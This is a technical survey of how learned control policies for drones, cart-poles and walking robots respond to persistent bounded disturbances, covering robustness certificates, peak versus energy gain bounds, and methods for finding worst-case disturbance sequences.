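# Robustness of learned control policies to persistent perturbations and wind

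## Learned controllers, disturbances and what a certificate states

A learned control policy is a neural network that steers a physical system. Many times a second, it receives measurements of the system and returns a command for the motors. Engineers train the policy, usually in simulation, instead of writing the control law by hand as they did in the past. The standard example of such a system is a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes an early network that turned a quadrotor's state directly into motor commands and steadied the vehicle even after it was thrown upside down at 5 m/s. The same review lists robustness to real-world disturbances as a key gap. A robust policy keeps the system working, in a sense that must be specified, while something outside its control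 pushes on the vehicle or distorts the measurements.

### The feedback loop

*A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (2026) trains networks to keep a drone hovering one metre above a marked spot. The networks have 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and four outputs, and the paper reports that the drone settles within 2% of the target.

The drone is the plant. Its state x is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment: position, velocity, tilt, rotation rate, motor speeds. The measurement y is what the sensors report about that state. The policy π takes the measurement and returns the action u, here four motor commands. Time runs in steps, and

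x[t+1] = f(x[t], u[t], w[t]), with u[t] = π(y[t]).

The function f describes the physics, and w is the disturbance, meaning every input to the loop that the policy does not set. Substituting the second equation into the first gives the closed loop. Once training has fixed π, the starting state and w determine the whole flight.

The measurement can leave out much of the state. *RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) presents a network of only 2,084 parameters that holds position on ten different real quadrotors. The state in its training simulator includes the motor speeds and a random external force that stands in for wind. The measurement includes neither, so the network can respond to wind only through the wind's effect on position, tilt and velocity. The network also carries a few stored numbers from one step to the next, whereas the 17-input hover network has no memory of its own.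 The notation u = π(y) can also cover memory. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019), an early paper on proofs for neural networks in control loops, treats a finite history of measurements as part of x and y.

### Four places where a disturbance enters

For the drone's velocity, f is Newton's second law. *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems* (2023) gives the quadrotor equation with a separate term for outside forces. Over a short time step Δt, and with slightly different symbols, it becomes

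v[t+1] = v[t] + Δt · ( g + (F[t] + F_w[t]) / m ),

where g is gravity, F the thrust of the rotors, F_w the outside force and m the mass. The thrust depends on the drone's tilt and on the motor commands, and the commands depend on the measurement. A disturbance can therefore act on the measurement, on the action, on the force F_w, or on parameters such as m.

Sensor tampering corrupts the drone's measurements without changing the drone itself. If every position reading is 20 cm too far to the left, a policy that follows its readings perfectly will hover 20 cm too far to the right. Measurement errors can also be accidental. Eschmann and colleagues saw some drones bob up and down, and reproduced the bobbing in simulation by delaying the velocity reading by 10 to 30 milliseconds. *How to Model Your Crazyflie Brushless* (2026), which trains controllers for a palm-sized drone, adds random errors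 of up to 15° to the measured attitude during training, because the drone's axes, the tracking cameras' axes and the direction of gravity never align exactly.

Actuator faults act on the command after it leaves the network. *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (Glossop, Panerati and colleagues, 2022) imitates them by altering the thrust commanded from each motor. The RAPTOR experimenters created a physical fault by replacing one, two or three of the two-bladed propellers with three-bladed ones. The drone still flew, although every drone in training had four identical rotors. The policy's own error can also be modelled as a change to the command. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) trains a network to imitate a slower controller that recomputes an optimal plan at every step,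 and treats the difference between the two as a disturbance the control loop must tolerate.

Glossop and colleagues model wind as a force, F_w, on the drone's centre of mass. Without correction, a steady force of 1 newton moves a 1 kg drone half a metre in the first second. To hold its position, the drone has to lean into the wind by about six degrees.

A payload changes the mass m, which divides every force in the equation. The same command therefore produces less acceleration on a heavier drone, and the size of the error depends on what the policy commands. Eschmann and colleagues loaded a quadrotor with up to 1.2 kg of water bottles, for a take-off weight of 2.4 kg, and it could still hover. Friction has a similar effect in wheeled and walking robots. Parameters mostly stay constant during a flight, and the RAPTOR simulator draws them once per training episode, whereas a wind force can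 change at every step.

Other papers classify disturbances a little differently. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a set of over sixty test tasks, groups forces and parameters under "environment". It also includes disturbances to the reward, the score that guides training, as does *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025). A corrupted reward can spoil training, but a trained policy no longer uses the reward.

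There is no general ranking of how dangerous disturbances are at different entry points. Glossop and colleagues compared three entry points on the cart-pole task, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a hinged pole, and found that policies withstood altered actions better than altered measurements or outside forces. This ranking is rough because forces on the cart, measured in newtons, and changes to sensor readings, measured in radians, have no common scale.

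### From one altered image to a persistent perturbation

Much of the research on altered measurements grew out of work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input constructed to make a model err. In the best-known case, which *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) reproduces, adding a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier label it a gibbon. The change is smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, too small for an ordinary 8-bit image file to store. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains one quick way to construct such inputs, the fast gradient sign method. The attacker computes how the classifier's error would respond to a change in each pixel, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that raises the error. If the error responded in exact proportion to the changes,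 no other pattern that moved each pixel by at most ε would raise it more. Each attack aims to produce one wrong label for one input, and the attacker repeats the computation for the next photograph.

A control loop has no fresh start, because a wrong action changes the state from which the next measurement comes. Wang and colleagues accordingly allow the attacker to act at every step, for ever. They call the result a persistent perturbation: any sequence w[0], w[1], w[2], … with

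|w[t]| ≤ w̄ for every t ≥ 0.

The limit w̄ applies to each step separately, and nothing limits the total. Such a sequence may stay at zero for an hour and then jump, or switch sign at every step.

The missing limit on the total matters because much of control theory assumes one. A common measure of a signal is its energy, the sum of its squared values over all steps. Suppose a position sensor reads 1 cm too high, a hundred times a second. The energy of that error is 0.6 m² after a minute and 36 m² after an hour, and it grows without limit. A theorem for disturbances of finite energy covers a gust that dies away, but it does not cover the biased sensor or a steady breeze, whose small effects have time to accumulate.

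A limit on the disturbance at each step also cannot fully cover normally distributed noise, which has no largest value. Simulations often use such noise, and the RAPTOR simulator draws its outside force from a normal distribution. A proof that assumes |w[t]| ≤ w̄ applies only until a draw exceeds w̄.

### Wind as an adversary

Engineers often analyse wind as if an opponent chose the worst push at every moment, because a guarantee against every force up to some limit also covers natural wind within that limit. Suppose a proof shows that a drone stays within half a metre of its target under every sequence of forces below 2 newtons. The proof then covers any wind that exerts less than 2 newtons on the drone, and nobody needs to know how often gusts come or how long they last. Gu and colleagues give the same reason for including adversarial disturbances in their benchmark, arguing that where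 safety comes first, a policy has to perform in the worst case within a prescribed set.

Successful test flights do not prove that a controller can handle every disturbance a certificate would cover. A drone that has flown safely on a hundred windy afternoons has met only a hundred of the endless possible wind sequences, and the worst one may not be among them. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on a program that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output, start from the premise that testing alone cannot provide the guarantees that safety-critical uses require.

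Planning for the worst-case wind can worsen a controller's performance. In the simulated quadrotor flights of *Safe Non-Stochastic Control of Control-Affine Systems*, a competing method that guarded against the worst disturbance over its planning horizon took longer routes and sometimes collided because it finished its computations too late. The proof also expresses disturbances in newtons, while weather reports give wind speed in metres per second, and converting between them requires a model of the wind.

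### The five items of a certificate

In this field, a certificate is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for a stated model and set of disturbances. A reader needs five items to know what has been proved, and they are shown here for the cart-pole study by Wang and colleagues.

| Item | In the cart-pole study |
|---|---|
| Property | The pole's angle stays within a chosen limit |
| Model | Linear equations for cart and pole, in some runs with an allowance for modelling error |
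| Disturbance set | Any error in the measured angle up to a fixed size at each step |
| Time span | Every step from the start onwards, without end |
| Certain or probabilistic | Certain, if the model and its error allowance are right |

A limit on how much a network's action changes is easy to confuse with a guarantee that the control loop is safe. The limit concerns the network alone: for all measurements in some range, its output stays within computed bounds. It doesn't account for physics, so it doesn't establish where the drone goes. A constant command error equivalent to only 0.1 m/s² of acceleration moves a drone five metres in ten seconds if nothing corrects it, and whether the loop corrects it depends on the plant. A loop can be safe without a smooth policy. Wang and colleagues also certify a network whose output jumps between fixed levels, where a tiny change in measurement can move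 the action by a whole level while the pole stays within its limits.

A guarantee that the state stays within limits concerns the closed loop, and it is what someone flying near a wall wants to know. A guarantee that the total reward stays above a floor is different, because a drone can earn a higher reward while straying further from its target. The RAPTOR reward gives 1.5 points per step, minus the distance from the target in metres, with further deductions for turning away from the set heading, for abrupt commands and for leaving the permitted region. Suppose only the bonus and the distance count, over 500 steps (five seconds of flight). A drone that stays 25 cm off target earns 625 points. A drone that hovers perfectly for three seconds, then spends two seconds swinging out to one metre and back, at an average distance of half a metre, earns 650. If there is a wall half a metre from the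 target in the direction of the swing, the second drone hits it despite its higher score.

The proof is about a model of the machine, so it applies to the machine itself only as far as the model is accurate. Wang and colleagues allow for this by adding a block of bounded modelling error. When they learn the model from data, they estimate the size of that block by refitting the model to 100 resampled versions of the data and taking the largest deviation. They say the true error then lies inside the block with high probability, so the guarantee for the machine depends on a statistical estimate, even though the proof itself is mathematically certain.

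The set of disturbances that a certificate covers can be empty. A worked example in the tutorial by Li and colleagues shows how to check that an energy-like function of the state falls at every step, for every state in a square region. This is evidence of stability in still air with perfect sensors. The region also matters, because a result for starting states near the target does not cover a drone that starts far from it, such as one that someone has thrown. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) measures success by the volume of the region on which its certificate holds.

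Proofs may cover one step, a fixed number of steps or all future time. The time span matters in practice. Wang and colleagues remark that many trained cart-pole policies earn a perfect score over a training episode but become unstable when the simulation runs longer.

A guarantee is certain if it holds for every disturbance in the set, and probabilistic if it holds with a stated probability. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* gives a guarantee that is close to certain, since it holds "almost surely", meaning with probability one. It assumes that the noise is bounded and independent from step to step, so it does not cover an attacker who coordinates the errors over time, however small each error is.

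### Certificates and aircraft certification

Certification means something different in aviation, where an authority approves an aircraft for use after examining its design, its tests and much else. A theorem about a drone's equations could be one piece of evidence for that approval, but it is not itself an approval, and an aircraft can be approved without one.

European rules for learned systems are still being developed. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposal on AI in November 2025. Its specifications cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and EASA says they are meant to maintain the current level of safety. According to Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning but leaves reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind most of the drone policies above, for a later extension. A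 draft guidance paper that EASA released in June 2026 does cover reinforcement learning. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that in September the agency had yet to respond to public comments on the proposal, and that a second proposal will apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

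## Why a lasting perturbation does more harm than a single one

A control loop carries part of every push over into its next state, so pushes that do little harm one at a time can add up. The smallest loop that shows this has a single number as its state:

x[t+1] = a · x[t] + w[t], with x[0] = 0 and |w[t]| ≤ 1.

Let x be a drone's distance from its target along one line. Suppose that an uncontrolled drone stays wherever the last push left it, so that x[t+1] = x[t] + u[t] + w[t], and that the policy is u[t] = −k · x[t]. A neural network is more complicated, but a smooth one behaves much like this close to the target. The closed loop then has a = 1 − k, so k = 1.9 gives the case a = −0.9. This policy overcorrects. It commands almost twice the move that the drone needs, so the drone ends up nearly as far away on the other side.

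### Same limit, different timing

A single push of 1 moves the overcorrecting drone to 1, after which it swings to −0.9, 0.81 and −0.73. It is within 0.1 of the target 22 steps after the push. A constant push of 1 does little more harm. The drone moves to 1, 0.1, 0.91 and 0.18 and eventually settles at 1/1.9, or about 0.53, because each new push partly cancels what remains of the previous one.

The effects of pushes that alternate between +1 and −1 build up, because each push arrives as the drone is swinging in the same direction. The state goes 1, −1.9, 2.71, −3.44, and after t pushes its size is 10 · (1 − 0.9^t). It passes 9 at the 22nd push and approaches 10.

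Random pushes rarely carry the drone nearly this far. If each push is drawn independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, its variance is 1/3. The long-run variance V of the state then satisfies V = 0.81 V + 1/3, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.3. At any given step, the probability that the drone is more than 9 units from the target is below one in 10^20.

A gentler policy with k = 0.1 removes a tenth of the error at each step, so a = 0.9. The worst case is now the constant push.

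| Pushes, each at most 1 in size | Overcorrecting policy (a = −0.9) | Gentle policy (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| One push | 1, then fades | 1, then fades |
| Constant | settles at 0.53 | builds up to 10 |
| Alternating in sign | builds up to 10 | settles into swings of 0.53 |
| Independent and random | standard deviation 1.3 | standard deviation 1.3 |

The worst timing for the pushes depends on the control loop, which includes the policy, so retraining can turn a drone that is vulnerable to a steady breeze into one vulnerable to rapid reversals. A test with random pushes would miss this change, because random pushes produce the same spread under both policies. With k = 1, the policy cancels the whole error at every step, so no sequence of pushes can move the drone further than 1.

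The two policies handle outside pushes equally well but differ in how they respond to false measurements. Each policy multiplies any error in the position reading by k before it reaches the drone. If the reading can be wrong by up to 1, the gentle policy passes on errors of at most 0.1, which can build up to a deviation of 1. The overcorrecting policy passes on errors of up to 1.9, and if they alternate in sign, the deviation can approach 19.

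### The impulse response and the L1 norm

The same reasoning works for any linear loop, meaning one in which the effects of separate pushes simply add. Start the loop at rest, give it one push of size 1, and record the deviation after one step, two steps and so on. These numbers, h[0], h[1], h[2], …, are the impulse response. In the example they are 1, a, a², a³. The state at time T is then

x[T] = h[0] · w[T−1] + h[1] · w[T−2] + … + h[T−1] · w[0].

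An attacker who wants x[T] to be as large as possible can deal with each term on its own, pushing with full strength in the positive direction where h is positive and in the negative direction where h is negative. Every term then counts with its full size. For pushes of at most w̄, the deviation can come as close as the attacker likes to, but never exceed,

w̄ · ( |h[0]| + |h[1]| + |h[2]| + … ).

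The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the system, also called its peak gain. *On Computing the Worst-Case Peak Gain of Linear Systems* (Balakrishnan and Boyd, 1992) gives the result in this form. For both drones above, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 10. A constant push produces the sum without absolute values, so terms of opposite sign cancel. When several disturbances act at once, such as wind along one axis and an error in one sensor, each has its own impulse response, and their worst-case effects add.

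The sum has infinitely many terms, and stopping early always underestimates it. The first 22 terms of the example add up to 9.0, so that figure can't serve as a guarantee. Balakrishnan and Boyd therefore derive an upper and a lower limit for the remainder. For a loop with n state variables, the upper limit is at most 2n times the lower one, and the gap between them shrinks to zero as the computation includes more terms.

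Many real control loops oscillate, moving several steps in one direction before turning back. Suppose a loop's response to a single push completes a swing every 20 steps and loses 5% of its size per step, so that h[k] = 0.95^k · cos(18° · k). Under a constant push of 1, the state peaks at 3.4 and settles near 1.0. A push of the same size that reverses every ten steps, in time with the swing, drives the state up to 12.9 through resonance. Wang and colleagues attribute the success of their attack on the cart-pole to resonance, and add that random simulation usually fails to excite it. Natural wind is unlikely to reverse every ten steps for long, so the worst case here may be far worse than anything encountered in test flights.

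### Limits on size and limits on energy

Suppose instead that the attacker has a total energy of 1, the energy of one full push. The best plan is to spread it in proportion to the impulse response, with the largest push, about 0.44, at the end. The deviation then reaches the square root of h[0]² + h[1]² + …, which is about 2.3 in the example. The 22 alternating pushes that took the drone past 9 used 22 times as much energy.

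H-infinity methods, a large family of techniques in control engineering, limit the ratio between the energy of the deviation and the energy of the disturbance. The square root of the largest such ratio is the H-infinity norm. Pearson and Boyd (1987), in *Design of l1 Optimal Controllers*, state that the L1 norm determines a system's peak gain, while the H-infinity norm determines its RMS gain. RMS, or root mean square, is a kind of average size over time.

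In the scalar example both norms happen to be 10, but they give different bounds on the deviation. If each push is no larger than 1, the energy of the disturbance over K steps is at most K, and the H-infinity norm limits the energy of the deviation to 100 K. Most of that energy could fall on one step, so this bound only limits the deviation at any single step to 10 · √K, which is 100 after a hundred steps and 1,000 after ten thousand. The L1 norm limits the deviation to 10 at every step, however long the flight. Averages can hide short excursions in the same way. For example, a drone that spends 99% of its time exactly on target and 1% of it a metre away has an RMS error of only 10 cm.

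Boyd and Doyle (1987), in *Comparison of peak and RMS gains for discrete-time systems*, point out that a system can have a small response at every frequency and still greatly amplify peaks. They also prove that for a linear system with n state variables, the L1 norm is at most 2n + 1 times the H-infinity norm. That factor is 3 for the scalar loop and 25 for a drone model with twelve state variables. An H-infinity result therefore also limits peak amplification, but the limit gets looser as the number of state variables grows.

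Control theorists took up the peak-limited problem directly in the 1980s. Vidyasagar (1986), in *Optimal rejection of persistent bounded disturbances*, sought the controller that minimises the largest output when the disturbance is any signal of unit amplitude passed through a stable filter. Dahleh and Pearson (1986), in *l1-Optimal-Feedback Controllers for Discrete-Time Systems*, solved the discrete-time case with one input and one output using linear programming, which minimises a linear function under linear constraints.

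The energy measure remains common in work on neural networks. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, compare two runs of the same loop under different disturbances. Their certificate limits the accumulated squared difference between the outputs to a multiple of the accumulated squared difference between the disturbances, plus an allowance for different starting states. The main matrix conditions grow only with the width of the network's last two layers, regardless of depth, which makes large networks manageable. But such a certificate measures overall sensitivity and does not by itself set a fixed limit on how close the system can come to a wall.

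The H-infinity norm is appealing partly for computational reasons. Balakrishnan and Boyd observed that the effort needed to compute it depends only on the desired accuracy and the number of state variables. For the L1 norm, the effort also depends on the particular system, and they knew of no way to avoid this. Computing the L1 norm takes more terms when the system's response fades slowly.

### Small errors in every action

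Suppose a proof shows that no allowed measurement error changes the network's action by more than 0.1. For the gentle drone with a = 0.9, an error of 0.1 in the same direction at every step produces deviations from the target of 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271, which build up to 1.0. That is ten times the deviation a single error could cause, even though the guarantee holds at every step.

The accumulated error depends on the loop. With a = 0.99, the same limit of 0.1 allows a deviation of 10. With a = 1, the drone never corrects any of its deviation and drifts without end. With a = 1.1, its deviation exceeds 100 after 49 steps.

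A large error in one action can also be harmless. Suppose the gentle drone's policy gets one action wrong by 5, fifty times the limit above. The drone jumps to 5, and feedback then removes a tenth of the remaining deviation at each step. The deviation falls below 0.5 after 22 steps and below 0.05 after 44. Applying the limit to each action would reject this policy, although the error does no lasting damage unless there is an obstacle within 5 units or the drone behaves differently that far out.

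These sums assume the limit of 0.1 holds in every state the drone can reach. Policies trained to imitate an expert often lack such a limit, because their developers measure the errors only in states the expert visited. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) calls this the on-expert error and distinguishes it from the trajectory error, which builds up once the learned policy is in control.

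Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that the difference between the two can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the plant is stable both on its own and under the expert's control. A scalar loop, x[t+1] = a · x[t], shows how a small error can do this. Suppose the expert achieves a = 0.95, and the copy's action is off by 0.1 · x. At a distance of 0.01 from the target, this error is only 0.001, but it raises a to 1.05, so the deviation doubles about every 14 steps.

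The proof considers two possible plants, each with an expert that stabilises it but not the other. The learner has too few demonstrations to tell which plant it faces, and any policy that imitates the expert well makes one of the two unstable. In the accompanying simulations on a hard but stable plant, sending no command or random commands caused larger errors at first, but those errors didn't accumulate, and both eventually did better than every learned policy tested.

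The result applies only to smooth copies with at most simple added noise, made by a learner that does not know the plant and cannot practise on it. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations cover a wide enough spread of states.

### The first attacks on trained policies

The first attacks on reinforcement learning policies perturbed images and were computed without considering the plant. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three different algorithms to train networks to play four Atari games from the screen image. They applied the fast gradient sign method to every image the network received. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, changing each pixel by 0.001 cut the score by half or more in many cases. That change is about a quarter of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Perturbations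 computed on a different network trained for the same game also lowered the score, though less.

Huang and colleagues measured scores over whole games, so their results include the effects of feedback, but their attack did not take feedback into account. It computed each perturbation separately to make the network's currently preferred action less likely, without modeling what the replacement action would lead to. This is like pushing the scalar loop at full strength on every step without considering the sign. The experiments therefore showed that the networks were vulnerable, but the worst possible loss could be much greater than what they measured.

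Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) objected in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that attacking every step ignores how successive observations are related and makes detection more likely. In their example from Pong, a simple table-tennis game, the ball is far from the paddle at step 25, and a perturbed image has no effect on the score. At step 84, a similar perturbation makes the network move the paddle down instead of up, so it misses the ball.

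The timed attack is applied only at steps where the network's strongest and weakest action preferences differ by more than a threshold. Averaged over five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the score as much as attacking all of them. The gentle drone shows a similar effect. In a flight of 100 steps, 25 evenly spaced pushes in the same direction move it by 2.9 at most, whereas 25 in a row move it by 9.3, nearly as far as pushing on all 100.

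The network's preference is only a proxy for the harm that a wrong action will do later. Lin and colleagues formulated the full problem of choosing both the moments and the perturbations to minimise the total reward, but did not try to solve it because its size grows exponentially with the length of the game. In their second attack, they used a learned model to predict future screen images, planned a sequence of actions leading to a chosen state, and perturbed the current image so that the network would take the first action. They then planned again from the next image. In three of the five games, this steered the network to the chosen state within 40 steps more than 70% of the time. The attack did worse in the two games with many randomly moving enemies, where the predictions were less accurate.

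According to *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, the developers of early defences also had no practical way to build an adversary that estimates long-term reward, and the resulting policies were not robust enough against stronger attacks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained such an adversary in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. They note that attacking a fixed policy is itself a sequential decision problem, which reinforcement learning can tackle. A strong earlier attack had stopped two simulated walking robots and cut their reward to less than a tenth of normal. The trained adversary made them move in the wrong direction and collect a negative reward. Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) still use this approach to test their defences in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State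 Perturbations*.

Zhang and colleagues also showed that a policy can be vulnerable even if it is not a neural network. They computed the best policy for a small grid world exactly, as a table with one action per square. An attacker could repeatedly drive this policy into a trap by reporting a neighbouring square instead of the true one.

In a linear loop, a push has the same effect in every state, so one impulse response is enough to find the worst sequence. The grid world and Pong are different because there are some states from which the policy cannot recover. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with a narrow bridge. A policy can lose nearly all its information for a while in open terrain and still recover, but the same loss on the bridge makes crossing almost impossible.

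## Finding the worst disturbance sequence

Once training has fixed a policy, anyone can look for the disturbance sequence that does it the most harm. The task is to maximise

J(w[0], w[1], …, w[T−1]), with |w[t]| ≤ w̄ at every step,

where J measures the harm. It can be the largest deviation from the target, the total cost of the flight, or simply whether the robot falls. Trying every sequence is hopeless. Even if each push could only be +1 or −1, a flight of 100 steps would allow about 10^30 sequences.

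A disturbance sequence that drives a simulated drone into a wall proves a weakness, at least in that simulator, and anyone can replay it to check. Failing to find such a sequence does not prove the drone is safe, because the search may have been too weak.

A search therefore gives a lower limit on the worst possible damage, and a proof gives an upper limit. Wang and colleagues computed both for the cart-pole. The two limits are equal for errors of up to about 0.014° in the measured angle, so the worst case is known. For larger errors the limits differ, and the true worst case lies somewhere between them.

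### The sign attack

For the deviation at time T in a linear loop, the worst sequence takes its signs from the impulse response h, as described earlier:

w[t] = w̄ · sign(h[T−1−t]).

A neural network is not linear, so Wang and colleagues first approximate it with a linear function. They write the policy as π(y) = K·y + π₀(y), where K is a matrix and π₀ is the remainder. K can be the slope of the network at the target. If the network's output jumps and has no slope there, they compute linear upper and lower bounds on the output over some region and take K halfway between them. Replacing the network with K·y makes the loop linear, so its response to a brief error in the angle reading is easy to compute.

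The attack omits the remainder π₀, so the sequence it produces may not be the worst one for the real network. For example, suppose the motors of the overcorrecting drone, whose policy is u = −1.9 · x, can move it by at most 3 units in one step. The linear approximation leaves out this limit and predicts that alternating pushes will drive the drone almost 10 units from the target. In the actual loop, the same pushes drive it only 2.1 units away.

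Pushes of −1, +0.68 and −1 are even worse. They take the drone to −1, 1.58 and −2.42, and no sequence of allowed pushes takes it further. The middle push is weaker than the limit because it has to bring the drone to the point where the drone overcorrects most. A sign attack always pushes at full strength, so it can't find this sequence.

Wang and colleagues tested their attack on a small network with 16 neurons per hidden layer, using linear equations for the cart and pole. They measured angles in units of 0.014°, the largest error that an older proof method could handle. At attack level 5, the angle reading could be wrong by up to five units, or 0.07°. During a million steps of random errors, or more than five hours of simulated time, the pole's largest deviation was 5.2 units, with a standard deviation of 1.1. A designed sequence of 2,500 steps, lasting 50 seconds, caused a deviation of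 31.4 units.

The designed sequence moved the pole by only 0.44°, so the pole was far from falling. The attack disproved any claim that the angle stays within a limit smaller than 0.44°. The figures come from the 2019 preprint. The abstract of the published version, *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2020), repeats the claim that the attack significantly outperforms exhaustive random search but does not give these figures.

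A longer random test would barely have helped. The largest random deviation was 4.7 standard deviations, close to what a normal distribution predicts for a million draws. If the deviations do follow that distribution, a thousand times as many steps would raise the maximum only to about 6.7 units. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding from the random test that a deviation above 5.2 units has a one-in-a-million chance. That estimate may be fair for errors that are independent from step to step, but it doesn't apply to errors synchronized with the pole's swing.

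### Training a network to attack

Reinforcement learning can work without the plant equations and adequate linear approximation that the sign attack needs. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes the setting as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step, the attacker sees the true state x and picks a false measurement ŷ from a permitted set B(x). The policy acts on ŷ, but the plant evolves from x.

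Attacking a fixed policy is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker's action is the false measurement and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. When plant and policy involve no randomness, the lowest total reward V(x) that the attacker can force from state x satisfies

V(x) = min over ŷ in B(x) of [ r + γ · V(x′) ].

Here r is the reward the policy earns by acting on ŷ, x′ is the next state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly leads to the true worst case from any initial guess. Each pass multiplies the error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 44 passes.

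The computation is exact for a plant with few enough states to list in a table. In an example with three states, an attacker who misreports every state reduces the total reward of the best ordinary policy to zero. A policy that picks actions at random does better, because the false measurements don't affect its actions.

A walking robot has far too many states to list in a table, so in their 2021 work on learned adversaries, Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network as the attacker. The network reads the true state and proposes a change to the measurement, and the program clips that change to the permitted size. The policy then acts, and the training algorithm updates the attacker using the negative of the policy's reward. This method requires running the policy but not access to its internals. The table gives the average reward of four simulated robots over 50 episodes. The random noise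 and the trained attacker had the same limit on each measurement error.

| Simulated robot | No attack | Random noise | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

Random noise reduced the Ant's reward by less than a tenth, so someone testing only with random noise would have concluded that the policy was fairly robust. The contrast between random noise and the trained attacker was sharper for a Walker2d policy trained with protection against false measurements. Its average reward was 4,487 without noise, 4,867 with random noise, and 2,908 against the trained attacker.

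Zhang and colleagues call this attack "optimal" in quotation marks because a trained network only approximates the best attacker. The result also depends on the training settings. They report the most damaging attacker from many training runs, but a better attacker might do more harm.

### Searching during a single flight

Training an attacker takes many simulated runs. Ghai, Snyder and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Disturbances for Controller Verification*, present a method called MOTR that adapts the disturbance while the controller is running. It needs linear equations for the plant but no access to the controller's code. It uses only the commands that the controller issues, and sets each disturbance to a weighted sum of the last H of them:

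w[t] = M₁·u[t−1] + M₂·u[t−2] + … + M_H·u[t−H].

After every step, MOTR computes the weights that would have caused the highest cost so far. If the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic, such as squared distance plus squared effort, then the cost is very nearly a quadratic function of the weights. Maximising such a function can be hard because it may have several separate peaks, but limiting the overall size of the weights makes it a trust region problem, which efficient algorithms can solve. MOTR also adds a random term before maximising, which keeps the weights from changing too sharply between steps.

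Ghai and colleagues prove a bound on MOTR's regret, which is the cost that the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight, would have caused minus the cost that MOTR caused. The expected regret over T steps grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so halving it takes a run about four times as long.

This is weaker than a guarantee of finding the worst sequence. The comparison covers only disturbances of the form above with fixed weights. It also reuses the commands the controller actually gave, so it leaves out how the controller would have responded to a different disturbance. The factor in front of √T depends on the plant and can be large.

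Ghai and colleagues first tested MOTR on 11 randomly generated linear plants, in runs of 200 steps. They scored each source of disturbance on a scale where the most damaging one gets 1. Against a standard controller that minimises a quadratic cost, MOTR scored 1.00, while pushes of the same size in random directions at each step scored 0.33. Sine waves with tuned frequencies scored 0.56, and the classical H-infinity disturbance scored 0.98. The H-infinity disturbance is the worst case against a controller designed by the same theory. Against that controller, it scored 1.00 and MOTR scored 0.997, a near tie, as expected from the theory.

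The wind test used AirSim, a drone simulator, and PX4, one of the most common autopilots for quadrotors. MOTR treats PX4, a hand-designed controller, the same way it treats a neural network. Ghai and colleagues fitted a linear model with 13 state variables to simulated flight near hover. MOTR then chose a new three-dimensional wind vector every quarter of a second, up to a fixed maximum strength. The team ran 15 trials for each source of disturbance.

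Large vertical gusts, up or down, were the most effective disturbances. Against AirSim's own simpler controller, the H-infinity disturbance did almost as much harm as MOTR. PX4 adapted to the vertical gusts, so the H-infinity disturbance did less harm, but MOTR changed its gusts in response and stayed effective. The regret theorem does not cover this test because a quadrotor's dynamics are not linear.

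### Attacks on walking robots

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attack so far on real learned controllers in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, using the four-legged robot ANYmal. They began with a simple policy that walks without seeing the terrain. In simulation, they commanded the robot to walk over flat ground at 0.4 m/s and pushed its body with horizontal forces of up to 100 newtons along each axis, roughly the weight of a 10 kg load.

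Four common random tests used a constant push, pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a short impact. None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. A trained attacker with the same force limit made it fall every time. By the usual statistical rule, no falls in 1,000 independent trials means the chance of a fall is probably below 0.3%, but only for pushes drawn at random in the same way as in the test.

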